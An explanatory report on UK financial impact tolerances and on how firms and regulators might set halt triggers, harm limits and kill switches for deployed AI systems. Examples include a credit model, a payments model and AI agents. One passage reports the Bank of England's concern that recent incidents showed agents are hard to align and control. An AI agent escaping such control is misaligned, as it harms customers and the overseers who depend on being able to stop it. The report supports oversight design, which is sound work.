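# Setting impact tolerances and halt triggers for deployed AI systems

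## What is an impact tolerance?

An impact tolerance is a limit, set in advance, on the most disruption to an important service that a firm can tolerate. UK financial regulators began requiring firms to set these limits in response to ordinary computer failures at banks. Companies that use AI systems to judge loan applications, monitor payments or answer customers face a similar problem. If a system starts to go wrong while people are relying on it, somebody has to decide whether to restrict it, restore an earlier version or switch it off. That decision is hard to make well if nobody has agreed beforehand what would justify it.

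An AI service can keep running while its outputs get worse. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, imagines a lender that uses a model to score credit applications and then moves into a new group of customers. The model scores these customers less and less accurately but still returns every score on time, so monitoring that checks only whether the service is up detects no problem. Shelby calls this service "continuously available and continuously wrong". When someone at the lender eventually notices, colleagues have to argue about whether the errors are bad enough to stop the model while it continues to approve and refuse loans. Shelby proposes that the lender decide in advance "how bad is too bad", by extending its impact tolerances to cover whether a service is correct as well as whether it is running. Shelby supports the proposal with stylised examples but no results from a firm that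 has tried it.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system through a "stop" button or something similar. But *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that legislators have rarely specified who may press it and when. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in seven. Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained. That figure needs some care because collections of harmful incidents tend to leave out systems that somebody stopped in time. Also, where a stop was possible but absent, Perez looked for missing legal authority or technical means, not for a missing agreement about when to act.

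Such an agreement takes the form of a halt trigger, a condition written down in advance that requires a firm to restrict, roll back or stop a deployed system. Shelby's lender might write that staff will take the model offline the same day if a weekly check finds that more than 3% of its approvals were wrong. Rollback means replacing the current version of a system with an earlier one. It would probably not help this lender, because last year's model was built with no more information about the new customers than this year's. The fallback is whatever delivers the service while the AI system is off, such as people, older software or another supplier. Shelby insists that a fallback must exist in practice as well as on paper. A bank that replaces its rule-based payment monitoring with a machine-learning model and then dismantles the old rules may have no fallback. Human reviewers count as a fallback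 only if the bank still employs enough of them and they can still do the work unaided.

### Where the practice came from

Two authorities supervise large UK banks and insurers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, is responsible for the safety and soundness of these firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is responsible for protecting consumers and keeping markets working properly. Both had to deal with the failure at TSB.

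In April 2018 TSB, a retail bank with 5.2 million customers, moved its data to a new computer platform. The data arrived safely, but the platform immediately began to fail, disrupting branch, telephone, online and mobile banking together. The failure affected all of the branches and a large share of the customers, and TSB did not get back to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in redress, and the Bank of England announced that the two regulators had fined it £48.65 million. The PRA also fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its outsourcing properly, according to a later Bank of England news release.

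TSB's failed migration may have contributed to the rules, but it is too simple an explanation for them. The timing fits, since *Building the UK financial sector's operational resilience* (2018), a discussion paper from the Bank of England, PRA and FCA, proposed in July 2018 that firms set impact tolerances. But the foreword mentions only "recent high-profile disruptive events", without naming a bank, and the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was by then already working on a limit for how long a cyber incident could interrupt vital financial services. The authorities also had a broader concern than one bad migration. They thought firms might be choosing which computer systems to upgrade based on age, failure record or replacement cost, which reveal little about which failures would hurt the public. A bank might see an outage as a manageable loss when its regulators saw it as a threat to customers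 or to the financial system.

So the authorities proposed to start from the service people receive, and to have boards assume that the systems underneath it would fail at some point. They consulted on detailed rules in December 2019 and published the final rules in March 2021. Firms had until 31 March 2022 to identify their important services and set a tolerance for each, and until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within them.

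### The procedure

The PRA's supervisory statement *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021) sets out what the PRA expects of banks, building societies, the larger investment firms and insurers.

A firm begins by identifying its important business services. A business service delivers a specific outcome to an identifiable user outside the firm. This excludes payroll, whose users are inside the firm, and "mortgages", which is a whole line of business containing many services. The PRA considers a service important if disruption to it could endanger the firm's safety and soundness, the protection of insurance policyholders or, for firms of sufficient size, the stability of the UK financial system. The PRA expects a relatively short list, and one practical test for including a service is whether the firm could set and check a tolerance for it.

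The firm then sets an impact tolerance for the service, which is the maximum tolerable level of disruption, expressed as a length of time together with any other relevant measure. The PRA suggests that the firm suppose the service is unavailable for some period and ask whether that would put the firm, its policyholders or the financial system at risk. If not, the firm considers longer periods until it finds one that would. A firm that concludes that five days without the service would endanger UK financial stability must set its tolerance at less than five days. The tolerance must hold at the busiest times as well as at quiet ones. It can also combine time with quantity. For example, a firm might limit the number of hours a service can run below a certain percentage of its normal capacity. The Bank of England's own tolerance for CHAPS, the high-value payment system it operates, also combines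 the two, since every payment should settle by the end of the operating day, even in extreme circumstances.

The firm then maps the service by documenting the people, processes, technology, facilities and information needed to deliver it. The map also covers outside suppliers, and the firm stays responsible if one of them fails. An AI model that supports an important service is also a resource to map, though Shelby warns that firms often overlook such models because they come inside a supplier's product or because a delivery team adds them to a workflow without recording them.

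Once it has the map, the firm tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. The PRA suggests basing these on past incidents and near misses at the firm, elsewhere in finance, or in other industries and countries. A firm can make a scenario harsher by removing more resources, removing different ones, or keeping a resource unavailable for longer, and it can use the map to identify which removals would do the most harm. Tests range from discussions on paper to exercises on live systems. They focus on response and recovery because the starting point is that prevention has failed. They cover bad data as well as missing data, because a service that keeps running without enough integrity is outside its tolerance.

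Regulators do not expect a firm to pass every test. The 2018 discussion paper illustrates this with a two-day limit and four scenarios of increasing severity. A firm that recovers within two days in all but the most extreme scenario is resilient enough, and it would be disproportionate to demand more. A firm that also exceeds the limit in milder scenarios needs to become more resilient. The PRA wants firms to include some scenarios that they expect to fail, such as the loss of power or telecommunications across a region, because managers and supervisors learn from seeing the conditions under which a firm would exceed its limit.

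A firm must promptly fix any weakness found in testing. The PRA is unlikely to accept a complicated business model as an excuse. It does allow that rapid technological change may temporarily prevent a firm from staying within a tolerance, which could be generous to a firm whose AI supplier changes the underlying model without notice.

Finally, the board must approve and regularly review the list of services, the tolerances and a written self-assessment. Its members need not be technical experts, but between them they should know enough to challenge the managers. The PRA sees the tolerances mainly as a standard for deciding where to invest and how to prepare. They may also inform decisions during an incident, alongside other considerations, such as whether suspending the service would do less harm than continuing it.

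### Intolerable harm

The PRA's tests concern the firm, its policyholders and the financial system. Under the FCA's *Building operational resilience* (2021), a firm sets its tolerance at the first point where disruption would cause intolerable harm to consumers or put market integrity at risk.

When several firms asked what "intolerable" meant, the FCA declined to define it, saying that the answer differs from firm to firm. Instead, it gave factors to weigh, including the number and vulnerability of the people affected, how much money they lose, whether they lose access to a service, whether data is lost or corrupted, and whether the trouble spreads to other firms. The FCA also advised that intolerable harm is harm from which consumers cannot easily recover, as when a firm cannot put a client back into the correct financial position. It distinguished this from inconvenience and ordinary harm,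 which a firm can put right with no ill effects in the medium or long term.

For insurers, the Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2025) distinguishes three levels of increasing severity: inconvenience, harm and intolerable harm. Inconvenience is a short-lived problem with no adverse financial impact, though customers may still be unhappy afterwards. Harm puts customers at a disadvantage and some have complained, but the firm can repair their finances. Signs of intolerable harm include distress and damage to the firm's soundness. The association suggests combining these signs with the percentage of customers or transactions affected, which gives a firm something it can count.

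The FCA's examples show how firms can turn this judgement into a number. One imaginary firm runs electronic wallets for more than eight million retail customers, who can reach their money only through a mobile app. The firm works out how many of them depend on the wallet alone to pay their bills, finds that some have no card for withdrawing cash, and sets a tolerance of two hours. A second imaginary firm handles motor insurance claims. Its customers need a courtesy car soon after an accident, and it sets a tolerance of two days. Each firm bases its number on who uses the service and what they would do without it, rather than on a formula.

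One respondent to the FCA's consultation objected that intolerable harm is too late a point to set an impact tolerance. The FCA replied that the tolerance does not stop firms from acting sooner, and that they should build enough resilience never to reach it. That seems right for a planning limit, but it would be a weak defence of a halt trigger set at the same point, because the system would stop only after customers had suffered harm they could not recover from.

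A firm regulated by both the PRA and the FCA may have two limits for one service. In the PRA's example, a custodian safeguards securities for small and medium-sized asset managers. After six hours of disruption, its customers have trouble settling transactions and risk harm. After eight hours, the damage to its reputation threatens the custodian itself. The custodian invests in its systems to stay within six hours, which also keeps it within the eight-hour limit. The regulators accept this if the firm has also tested with the longer limit in mind. The FCA is concerned that a short tolerance might narrow the range of severe events a firm considers.

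### What the limit leaves out

In setting a tolerance, a firm assumes that the disruption has happened. The PRA tells it to disregard the cause and the probability, and to consider one disruption at a time, however often disruptions may occur. This differs from treating risk as probability multiplied by damage, which can let a firm justify not preparing for a failure because it is improbable. The Bank of England, PRA and FCA's *Operational resilience* (2021) explains that the authorities believed many firms might not be planning on the basis that disruptions will occur, and so could not manage them well.

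A firm can set an impact tolerance without estimating how likely a failure is. This is useful for AI because a model released a few months ago has no long record of failures, so any estimate of how likely it is to fail badly would be close to a guess. However, the firm cannot judge from the tolerance whether deploying the model was worth the risk.

A firm can set a two-hour limit on disruption without considering what might cause it, but to test whether it can recover in that time, it has to imagine a specific failure. The PRA's advice to look at past incidents works best for kinds of failure that have happened before.

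A more awkward problem is that an impact tolerance ignores how often disruptions happen. The firm with the electronic wallets could be out of action for ninety minutes every Monday, or 78 hours over a year, and never exceed its two-hour tolerance. Respondents to the consultation raised the problem of several disruptions in a short period, but the FCA kept applying the tolerance to a single disruption so that it would accurately measure the most a firm can bear at once. In 2018 the authorities had suggested that firms could separately track the number of outages in a year and their total length. Similar tracking seems unavoidable for an AI system whose typical fault is a small error repeated thousands of times.

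The authorities also made time a compulsory measure, because they wanted firms to plan for threats that leave little time to react and wanted a common unit so that supervisors could compare firms. Some respondents thought that time would not always be the best measure, and some feared that firms would treat a compulsory number as a compliance exercise. The FCA's third imaginary firm gives these doubts some support. It is an asset manager whose service generates orders to buy and sell investments, and a fault can make an order late or wrong. The firm finds that it "cannot identify one overall tolerance", and the only figure in the example is a threshold of £30 million for paying out on trading errors. When a service delivers wrong results, the money lost may measure the damage better than the hours do. Shelby's lender is in a similar position.

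### Risk appetite and recovery time

Firms had ways of setting limits long before 2018, and two of them are easy to confuse with an impact tolerance.

A firm's risk appetite is the amount of risk it is willing to take, considering both likelihood and impact, so the impact it will accept depends on how likely the event is. An impact tolerance stays at the same high level of impact regardless of likelihood, as the PRA explains in a separate statement of policy. For example, if a flood closes a bank's main data centre, the bank has probably gone well beyond its risk appetite, but it is still within its impact tolerance if it restores payments soon enough.

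A recovery time objective is a target time for restoring something, usually a particular system. Suppose a bank sets a tolerance of eight hours for its payments service and a recovery time objective of two hours for the database behind it. If the database takes five hours to come back, the engineers have missed their objective, but the bank is still within its tolerance. In the 2018 discussion paper, an objective is a desired outcome that the firm expects to achieve with high probability, while a tolerance is an upper limit that it should exceed only in the most extreme scenarios. Under SS1/21, a firm should set recovery objectives for its systems that keep the service as a whole within its tolerance.

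Regulators elsewhere use similar concepts. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, uses the term "tolerance for disruption", which Protiviti quotes it as defining by what a bank is willing to accept across severe but plausible scenarios. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has financial firms analyse their impact tolerance for disruptions to information and communication technology, according to the vendor Drova. Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, requires tolerance levels for the longest interruption, the greatest loss of data and, as Mondaq summarises the standard, the minimum level of service that a firm can tolerate during a disruption. APRA's *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026) advises firms to start from their critical operations.

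## How have regulators tested these limits, and what do they ask of firms that use AI?

The Bank of England ran cyber stress tests in 2022 and 2024, in which groups of firms worked out how they would respond to a severe attack that corrupted data. In both tests, a firm could have kept its service running while producing wrong results, like Shelby's lender. The tests suggest that a firm with corrupted data may sometimes do less harm by missing its deadline than by resuming in time to meet it. This matters when a firm has to decide how long to keep a faulty AI system off.

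Regulators have since begun to add AI to their tests and have published guidance for firms that use it. But as of early December 2026, no financial regulator appears to have required a numerical halt trigger for an AI system.

### Payments to the wrong accounts

Firms set their own impact tolerances, but the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the stability of the whole financial system, has also set one for payments. In March 2021 it decided that after a cyber incident the system should still be able to make critical payments on the day they fall due. As of March 2024, payments were still the only service for which it had set a recovery time, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus*. The committee acknowledged from the start that rushing to recover by the end of the day could sometimes do more damage than missing the deadline, and it planned to use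 stress tests to explore this.

The 2022 test concerned retail payments. Participation was voluntary, and the PRA invited some smaller firms as well as ones large enough to affect the whole system. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes a scenario in which an attacker works with a malicious insider to change payee details at two firms at the same time, so that payments go to the wrong accounts. The firms detect and confirm the attack outside business hours. Participants could adapt the details to their own business and technology as long as the scenario stayed equally severe. They worked through it as a desktop exercise, and the Bank did not give them a pass or a fail.

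The results supported the committee's suspicion that when an attacker has corrupted the data, firms may be unable to make critical payments by the end of the value date, and that trying to do so could itself harm financial stability. Suppose a bank has 100,000 payments waiting one evening and knows that someone has altered some of the account numbers, but cannot yet tell which. If it releases them all before midnight, it meets the tolerance but sends some customers' wages and house deposits to the attacker, and may never recover them. If it holds them until it has checked the account numbers against a clean copy, every payment is late, but the bank can make the payments the next morning and extend overdrafts to customers who need money that night.

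Waiting can also do harm, because a company that does not receive a large payment may be unable to make its own, and if enough payments fail, people may lose confidence in the bank or the payment scheme. In March 2023 the committee revised its tolerance to allow for both problems (Bank of England, 2023). It still expects the financial system to be able to make payments on the value date in severe but plausible scenarios. But it also expects firms to plan, test and invest for cases where restoring the service would be harmful or impossible, so that they can limit the damage until the service returns. The committee also extended the tolerance from cyber incidents to all operational disruptions, presumably including those caused by a faulty AI model that corrupts payments.

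This takes a lot of preparation. Breeden and Mackinnon suggest offering customers emergency cash and longer overdrafts, and rerouting payments through another payment system, which works only if that system has enough capacity. The firm also needs clean data to compare with the corrupted data, and tools to compare them quickly. Because the attack was discovered outside working hours, they urge firms to review who can make decisions then. They also want the industry to agree on who will decide if its coordinating groups cannot decide quickly enough. A bank would need most of the same preparations before it could safely switch off an AI system that handles payments.

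The test did not examine how firms prevent or detect attacks, which is probably harder for AI. Participants knew from the start that somebody had tampered with their data. Staff at Shelby's lender would not know that anything was wrong, because an inaccurate credit score looks like any other until the borrower fails to repay. Detecting the error could therefore take far longer than the single day the payment firms had to recover.

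### Stopping and restarting

The 2024 test, also voluntary and exploratory, moved to settlement, the step after a trade in which the buyer receives the securities and the seller receives the money. *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (Mackinnon and Benjamin, 2025) describes three versions of the scenario: a suspected cyber attack, a confirmed attack and a longer one. Participants included universal and specialist banks and representatives of insurers and building societies, and some modelled the attack as customers of the disrupted services. Participants supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops.

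Some participants chose to process no transactions during the disruption. One reason was that having to reconcile those transactions later might delay their return to normal. Another was that they thought the FCA's rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from prioritising some customers over others. The FCA has since confirmed that firms should consider prioritising the payments that matter most to market integrity or financial stability. It thinks a firm that rigidly processes payments in the order they arrived is more likely to break the rules.

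The Bank had reservations about stopping everything. A firm that can process a few high-impact transactions by another route may keep an important market working while other transactions wait. But some participants had not tested all their workarounds, and a firm can prioritise only if it can tell from its data which transactions matter most. Similarly, a bank with a faulty fraud-screening model could hold most payments and have staff check the most urgent ones by hand, provided it had worked out beforehand how to recognise them.

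Firms also had to decide whether to disconnect from the shared systems through which they settle trades. Disconnecting can stop an attack from spreading, but it also stops all transactions, including those that a firm might have processed manually. The Bank suggests that firms find out whether they could keep a reduced connection. Participants acknowledged that getting outside assurance that it was safe to reconnect might take longer than either their own tolerances or the committee's would allow. A firm could then exceed its tolerance after the attack had ended, while it waited for that assurance. A firm that had switched off an AI model might face a similar delay, since someone would have to show that the fault was gone before the firm used the model again.

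One way the Bank lists to reduce instability is a "managed pause in processing", which gives firms time to establish which transactions are sound. But a firm may not know when the pause itself becomes a threat to financial stability. The test suggested that during a pause, customers whose trades did not settle would be short of cash they had counted on and might have to sell other assets in a hurry. Service providers were able to lend to them, but did not know enough about their finances to be sure of meeting demand in a longer incident. Traders might eventually withdraw from the market because they doubted that their trades would settle.

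Most participants did not have a mature understanding of the payments tolerance about three years after the committee set it, which is perhaps the most discouraging result for halt triggers. These firms had volunteered for the test, and the Bank thought their scenario modelling and recovery capabilities were mature. If they did not fully understand a published limit that consists of one deadline, staff at an ordinary firm may not fully understand a more complicated trigger for an AI model. However, the Bank did not report how many firms it meant by "most" or "some". Workshop participants also do not face the consequences of their decisions, so the results are better evidence of the problems firms discover when they think through a halt than of what they would do in a real one.

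### AI in the stress tests

The Bank has since renamed the exercise the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test and widened it beyond payments and settlement. It will invite all systemically important firms in rotation, and participation will remain voluntary, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page. The 2026 test covers disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers, and the Bank will publish the findings in summer 2027. In October 2026 the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, through which the industry and the authorities prepare for such disruptions, ran an industry-wide simulation of disruption at a global cloud provider.

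The 2027 test will include a scenario involving frontier models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It will examine how AI-related disruption could affect financial stability, and how firms and the wider sector would respond and restore their services. In an earlier exercise, due in December 2026, the financial authorities will rehearse coordinating their responses to several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI.

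Cyber attacks are the main concern behind these plans. Business Quarter reports that 88% of firms responding to research by the Bank and the FCA expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. The Bank is updating CBEST, its programme of security tests based on intelligence about real attackers. In July it also launched a forum where firms with access to advanced models share information with the authorities.

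The Financial Policy Committee's second concern is AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out sequences of actions on their own. In the summary of the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), it wrote that recent incidents had illustrated the difficulty of aligning and controlling agents, both individually and in groups. A bank whose own agent starts making bad payments can switch it off and has to decide when. An attacker who uses AI to break into a bank causes the kind of problem that the 2022 test posed, perhaps at several banks at once. Business Quarter's description of the 2027 test fits an attack better than a faulty agent, so the test may produce little evidence about when a firm should halt its own AI system.

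The Bank is simulating how AI agents might behave in financial markets. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank pointed to this work in April 2026, when it disputed criticism from Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was being too passive about AI. Its tests focus on herding, in which many agents respond to an event in the same way and worsen a fall in prices. AI could also feature in the Bank's next system-wide exploratory scenario, which tests how a shock spreads between different kinds of financial firm. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) quotes unnamed sources who described AI turmoil as one option and said that the Bank had made no decision.

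### Guidance for firms that use AI

International guidance comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In June 2026 it consulted on *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The final version, published in October, also contains twelve practices (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). The FSB describes the practices as a "menu" and does not intend them as an international standard. A small firm, or one that uses AI only for minor tasks, may need only some of them.

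The first four practices concern the whole firm. For example, its board should oversee the use of AI, and everyone should know who is responsible for what. The next four concern particular uses of AI. A firm should assess how important and risky each use is, both at the start and later on. It should also choose a suitable model, look after the data, and understand how far people can explain the model's results. If they cannot explain them well, the firm should consider other controls to compensate. For instance, a lender might limit the size of the loans that the model can approve alone.

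Under the ninth practice in its June draft, the FSB asks firms to test each use of AI and keep monitoring it, with more effort for more important or riskier uses. Shelby's lender should therefore watch its credit model more closely than a tool that summarises meetings. If it compared scores with repayments separately for each group of customers, it might discover fairly early that the model was failing on the new group. But the FSB leaves the lender to decide how many wrong approvals would justify taking the model offline.

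The tenth practice is human oversight, which should suit the importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. For example, a loan officer can review every application that a model recommends refusing. Nobody could usefully approve each step of an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour, so the firm would have to supervise it another way, perhaps by limiting what it can do and giving someone the authority to stop it.

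To prepare for incidents, firms should include AI scenarios in their cyber and technology exercises and share relevant information with the people who need it. They should also manage the risks to business continuity from relying on an outside supplier's AI. These last two practices are the closest to what UK firms already do with impact tolerances. A bank that tests whether it can restore payments within a day could add a scenario in which a supplier suddenly withdraws the model that screens them. The FSB also notes that a firm without AI may be less able to monitor and manage fraud. The same presumably applies to a firm that has switched off its fraud model, so the scenario should include the fraud that gets through while the model is off.

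In October 2026, the UK's FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on the FCA's supervision, discussions with the industry and AI Lab programmes. Such examples can influence what firms do, but they have less force than a rule. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA are also consulting on cyber risk guidance until 26 February 2027. According to Business Quarter, the guidance clarifies how existing requirements apply and adds no new ones.

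The AI Consortium, which advises the Bank and the FCA, has come closer to describing a halt trigger. Its members come from banks, technology companies and universities, and their views do not represent the policy of either authority. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, a Consortium workshop proposed four steps for a firm whose AI system no longer produces the expected outputs. The firm would identify the type of failure, detect it through observable signals, work out the minimum evidence needed for a diagnosis and then apply controls that it had defined in advance.

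At Shelby's lender, the failure would be inaccurate scoring of unfamiliar customers. The signal might be a rise in missed first repayments, and the evidence might be a comparison of scores with repayments in the new group. The control could be to send every application from that group to a human reviewer. The lender would still have to decide how large a rise in missed repayments should trigger the reviews. The workshop's four steps do not provide a number, and firms have few past failures to base one on. A member of the consortium suggested standardising reports of AI incidents so that firms could learn from each other's incidents.

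Another workshop highlighted failures that a single firm may not be able to see. Some problems spread within minutes, such as when a shared provider goes down. Others develop slowly as AI systems at many firms make similar mistakes, and may be visible only when somebody compares the firms. Suppose ten lenders use the same supplier's model and each has agreed to stop it if more than 3% of its approvals are wrong. If the rate is 2.9% at all ten, none of them will stop it, even though together they may be making many bad loans. The workshop concluded that supervisors should ask whether the wider system can observe, test and contain the behaviour of AI, as well as whether each firm can use it safely.

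### Proposals for a kill switch

Sarah Breeden, now the Bank's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability, raised the possibility of halting a whole market. In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech to a European Central Bank forum, she argued that existing regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (Breeden, 2026). She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes. The Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient, according to a news report on Euronext's website.

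Breeden suggested exploring whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch, which would limit or stop trading everywhere "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Exchanges already have automatic halts that respond to sharp price movements. A switch for faulty AI would presumably also need a way to tell that AI was the cause, and Breeden did not propose a level of losses, errors or price movements that would trigger it. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations that could help to answer such questions. For now, the idea is still being researched, and firms do not have to act on it.

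The need for such a switch depends on how much agents can do without a person's approval. Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and that shopping agents have so far mainly recommended purchases that people then make themselves, though both could change quickly. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI. That figure would include firms whose agents only gather research as well as those whose agents place trades, so it is a poor guide to how many firms could need to stop an agent quickly.

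In the speech, Breeden also asked whether important firms should prepare for system failures by having completely separate backup systems, or by being able to rebuild their core systems quickly from nothing. Alternatively, one bank could take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in a programme that Ukraine launched in 2022. Breeden was thinking of cyber attacks, but a bank could also use these arrangements if it had to halt an AI system on which its core services depended.

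Members of the AI Consortium had already discussed kill switches in February, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). They worried that agents could shorten decision times so much that the usual ways of escalating a problem might be too slow, which is an argument for stopping agents automatically. But some members questioned whether a kill switch could unintentionally disrupt critical functions. If several banks used the same model to screen payments for fraud, for instance, switching it off everywhere would stop its mistakes, but the banks might all have to check payments by hand at the same time.

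## Does a limit on disruption say when to switch a system off?

A firm's impact tolerance limits how long its customers can go without a service. It does not settle when a service that is still running has become too harmful to continue. A bank with an eight-hour tolerance for payments must restore them within eight hours of an outage. If its AI model starts sending some payments to the wrong accounts, the bank has to decide whether to interrupt payments itself, and the eight-hour limit does little to help it decide.

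A limit on disruption could even encourage the wrong decision. The harm from an outage grows while the service is off, but a faulty service does more harm the longer it runs. A bank that has set only an impact tolerance has a reason to leave a faulty model running, because the eight-hour limit starts only when the model stops.

### The relevant parts of SS1/21

In paragraph 3.15 of SS1/21, the PRA accepts that continuing a service through a disruption can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm cannot be sure enough of the integrity of the data behind the service, meaning that the data may be wrong or incomplete. Paragraph 3.16 adds that a tolerance should not force a firm into inappropriate action, and that firms should consider beforehand when they might choose not to resume a service on time. In paragraph 6.6, on testing, the PRA treats a service that is available but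 has insufficient integrity as outside its tolerance.

Paragraph 3.16 addresses a concern among some consultation respondents that the PRA would take action against any firm that exceeded its tolerance, even after a sophisticated cyber attack. The PRA replied in the Bank of England, PRA and FCA papers of March 2021 that firms must prepare to stay within their tolerances but may decide not to do so during a real disruption. The FCA's version of the rules, in the *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* part of its handbook, includes similar guidance that a firm should generally not stay within its tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to its clients. The FCA still expects firms to report any tolerance they fail to meet.

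The FCA also says that resuming a degraded service is usually appropriate only if the benefits outweigh the disadvantages of keeping the service off until it is fully fixed. A firm could apply the same test to a degraded service that is still running, which makes this the closest thing to a halt trigger in either regulator's rules. But the test is general, and managers applying it during an incident could easily disagree about the result.

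Neither regulator specifies how much lost integrity is too much. Suppose a bank's model sends 2% of payments to the wrong accounts. Under paragraph 6.6, the bank is outside its tolerance if 2% counts as insufficient integrity, but the PRA gives no figure. It is also unclear whether the bank is outside its tolerance from the first wrong payment or only once the errors have lasted longer than the time limit. The measures the PRA suggests combining with time, such as a percentage of normal capacity, don't capture errors in the work a service completes. A firm can add a measure of wrong results, but it has to choose the threshold itself.

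Firms that have considered the problem carefully disagree about when they can restart after their data is corrupted, for example by an extra digit added to every transfer. The Industry Working Group's *Cyber Threats and Data Recovery Challenges for FMIs* (2021) covers clearing houses, securities depositories and large-value payment systems, for which international guidance sets a target of recovering within two hours. Some of these institutions can consider restarting with some data missing or while they are still checking earlier transactions, but others must restore and check everything first. This depends partly on each institution's legal position, so a single figure for all firms may not be possible.

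### A second limit

A firm that runs an AI system therefore needs a harm limit as well, which is the most harm the system may cause before the firm must restrict or stop it. The firm might express this in money lost, wrong decisions or people affected. It can estimate whether it would stay within the limit as follows:

**harm before the stop ≈ harm rate × (detection delay + decision time + shutdown time)**

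The detection delay runs from when the system starts to misbehave until it meets the trigger. Decision time is how long people then take to order the stop, and is close to zero if the stop is automatic. Shutdown time is how long the system takes to stop causing harm after the order. The total harm done over these three periods must stay under the harm limit, and the outage that follows must stay within the impact tolerance. Any estimate of the total is rough, because harm rarely accumulates at a steady rate and some of it continues after the stop, as when a lender switches off its credit model but still has the bad loans.

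Car makers use the same sum under ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. The time a car takes to detect a fault plus the time it takes to reach a safe state must be less than the time between the fault and the resulting hazardous event (*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, 2024). A faulty payments model may cause many small losses instead of one hazardous event, but the bank can still calculate a deadline by dividing the harm limit by the harm rate. If the model costs customers £20,000 an hour and the harm limit is £120,000, the bank has six hours to detect the fault, decide what to do and shut the model down.

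The trigger must therefore come before the harm limit. If deciding and shutting down take an hour and a half, customers lose another £30,000 after the model meets the trigger, so the bank must set the trigger at £90,000 or less. *Technical specifications*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, applies the same principle to nuclear reactors. Each reactor has safety limits that protect the barriers holding in radioactivity. If an automatic device protects one of these limits, the operator must set it to correct the problem before the reactor exceeds the limit.

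Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had a position limit but no trigger for halting its trading system. On 1 August 2012, its order router sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million position limit. Knight had not linked the limit to any automatic control, and the limit did not appear in the tool staff used to monitor the account. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned.

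The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. At that average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second, too fast for anyone to make a decision. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the underlying error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Some faults can use up the whole harm limit before an automatic trigger responds. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes giving a service an error budget, which is the number of failures it may have in a period. A service that must work 99.999% of the time uses up its monthly budget in 26 seconds of total failure, and many monitoring systems take measurements less often than that. Google's solution is to reduce the harm rate by releasing a change to a small share of users first. If a faulty change reaches only 1% of users, the same budget lasts 43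 minutes. The bank could likewise start by giving a new model 1% of its payments, which would reduce the loss from the same fault to about £200 an hour.

### When a firm cannot meet both limits

Suppose the bank takes three hours to detect the fault, one hour to decide and half an hour to shut the model down. Customers lose £90,000, which is within the harm limit of £120,000. However, the fallback is staff who need 12 hours to get ready, and the bank's impact tolerance is eight hours. If the bank stops the model immediately, it exceeds the tolerance by four hours. If it leaves the model running for another five hours while the staff prepare, the outage lasts only seven hours, but customers lose £190,000.

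No stopping time satisfies both limits. The bank must stop the model within six hours of the start of the fault to stay under the harm limit, but must wait at least eight and a half hours to stay within the tolerance.

If the bank finds this conflict before deployment, it could, for example, train the staff to take over within eight hours. It could also give the model only half of the payments, so that a fault costs half as much per hour and the bank can wait while the staff prepare. If every solution is too expensive, the bank should probably not use the model for this task. Once an incident has begun, the bank can only choose which limit to break.

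Existing tests could reveal such conflicts. When a firm finds a scenario in which it would exceed a tolerance, the PRA expects the board to judge whether that is acceptable and explain its reasoning to supervisors. The bank could add a scenario in which it has to stop its own model, and the board could decide in advance which limit should take priority. Paragraph 3.16 gives the board some room to let the outage continue. But a long outage might be worse than some misdirected payments if it left customers unable to buy food or medicine.

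### Responses short of a full stop

Suppose the bank can also slow the model, and runs it at a fifth of its normal rate for the five hours while the staff prepare. Customers lose another £20,000 instead of £100,000, for a total of £110,000, and the full outage still lasts only seven hours. This meets both limits unless the bank's tolerance also covers reduced capacity, in which case the five slow hours may count as disruption too. The PRA advises firms that consider a partial recovery good enough to make clear in their tolerance what is acceptable.

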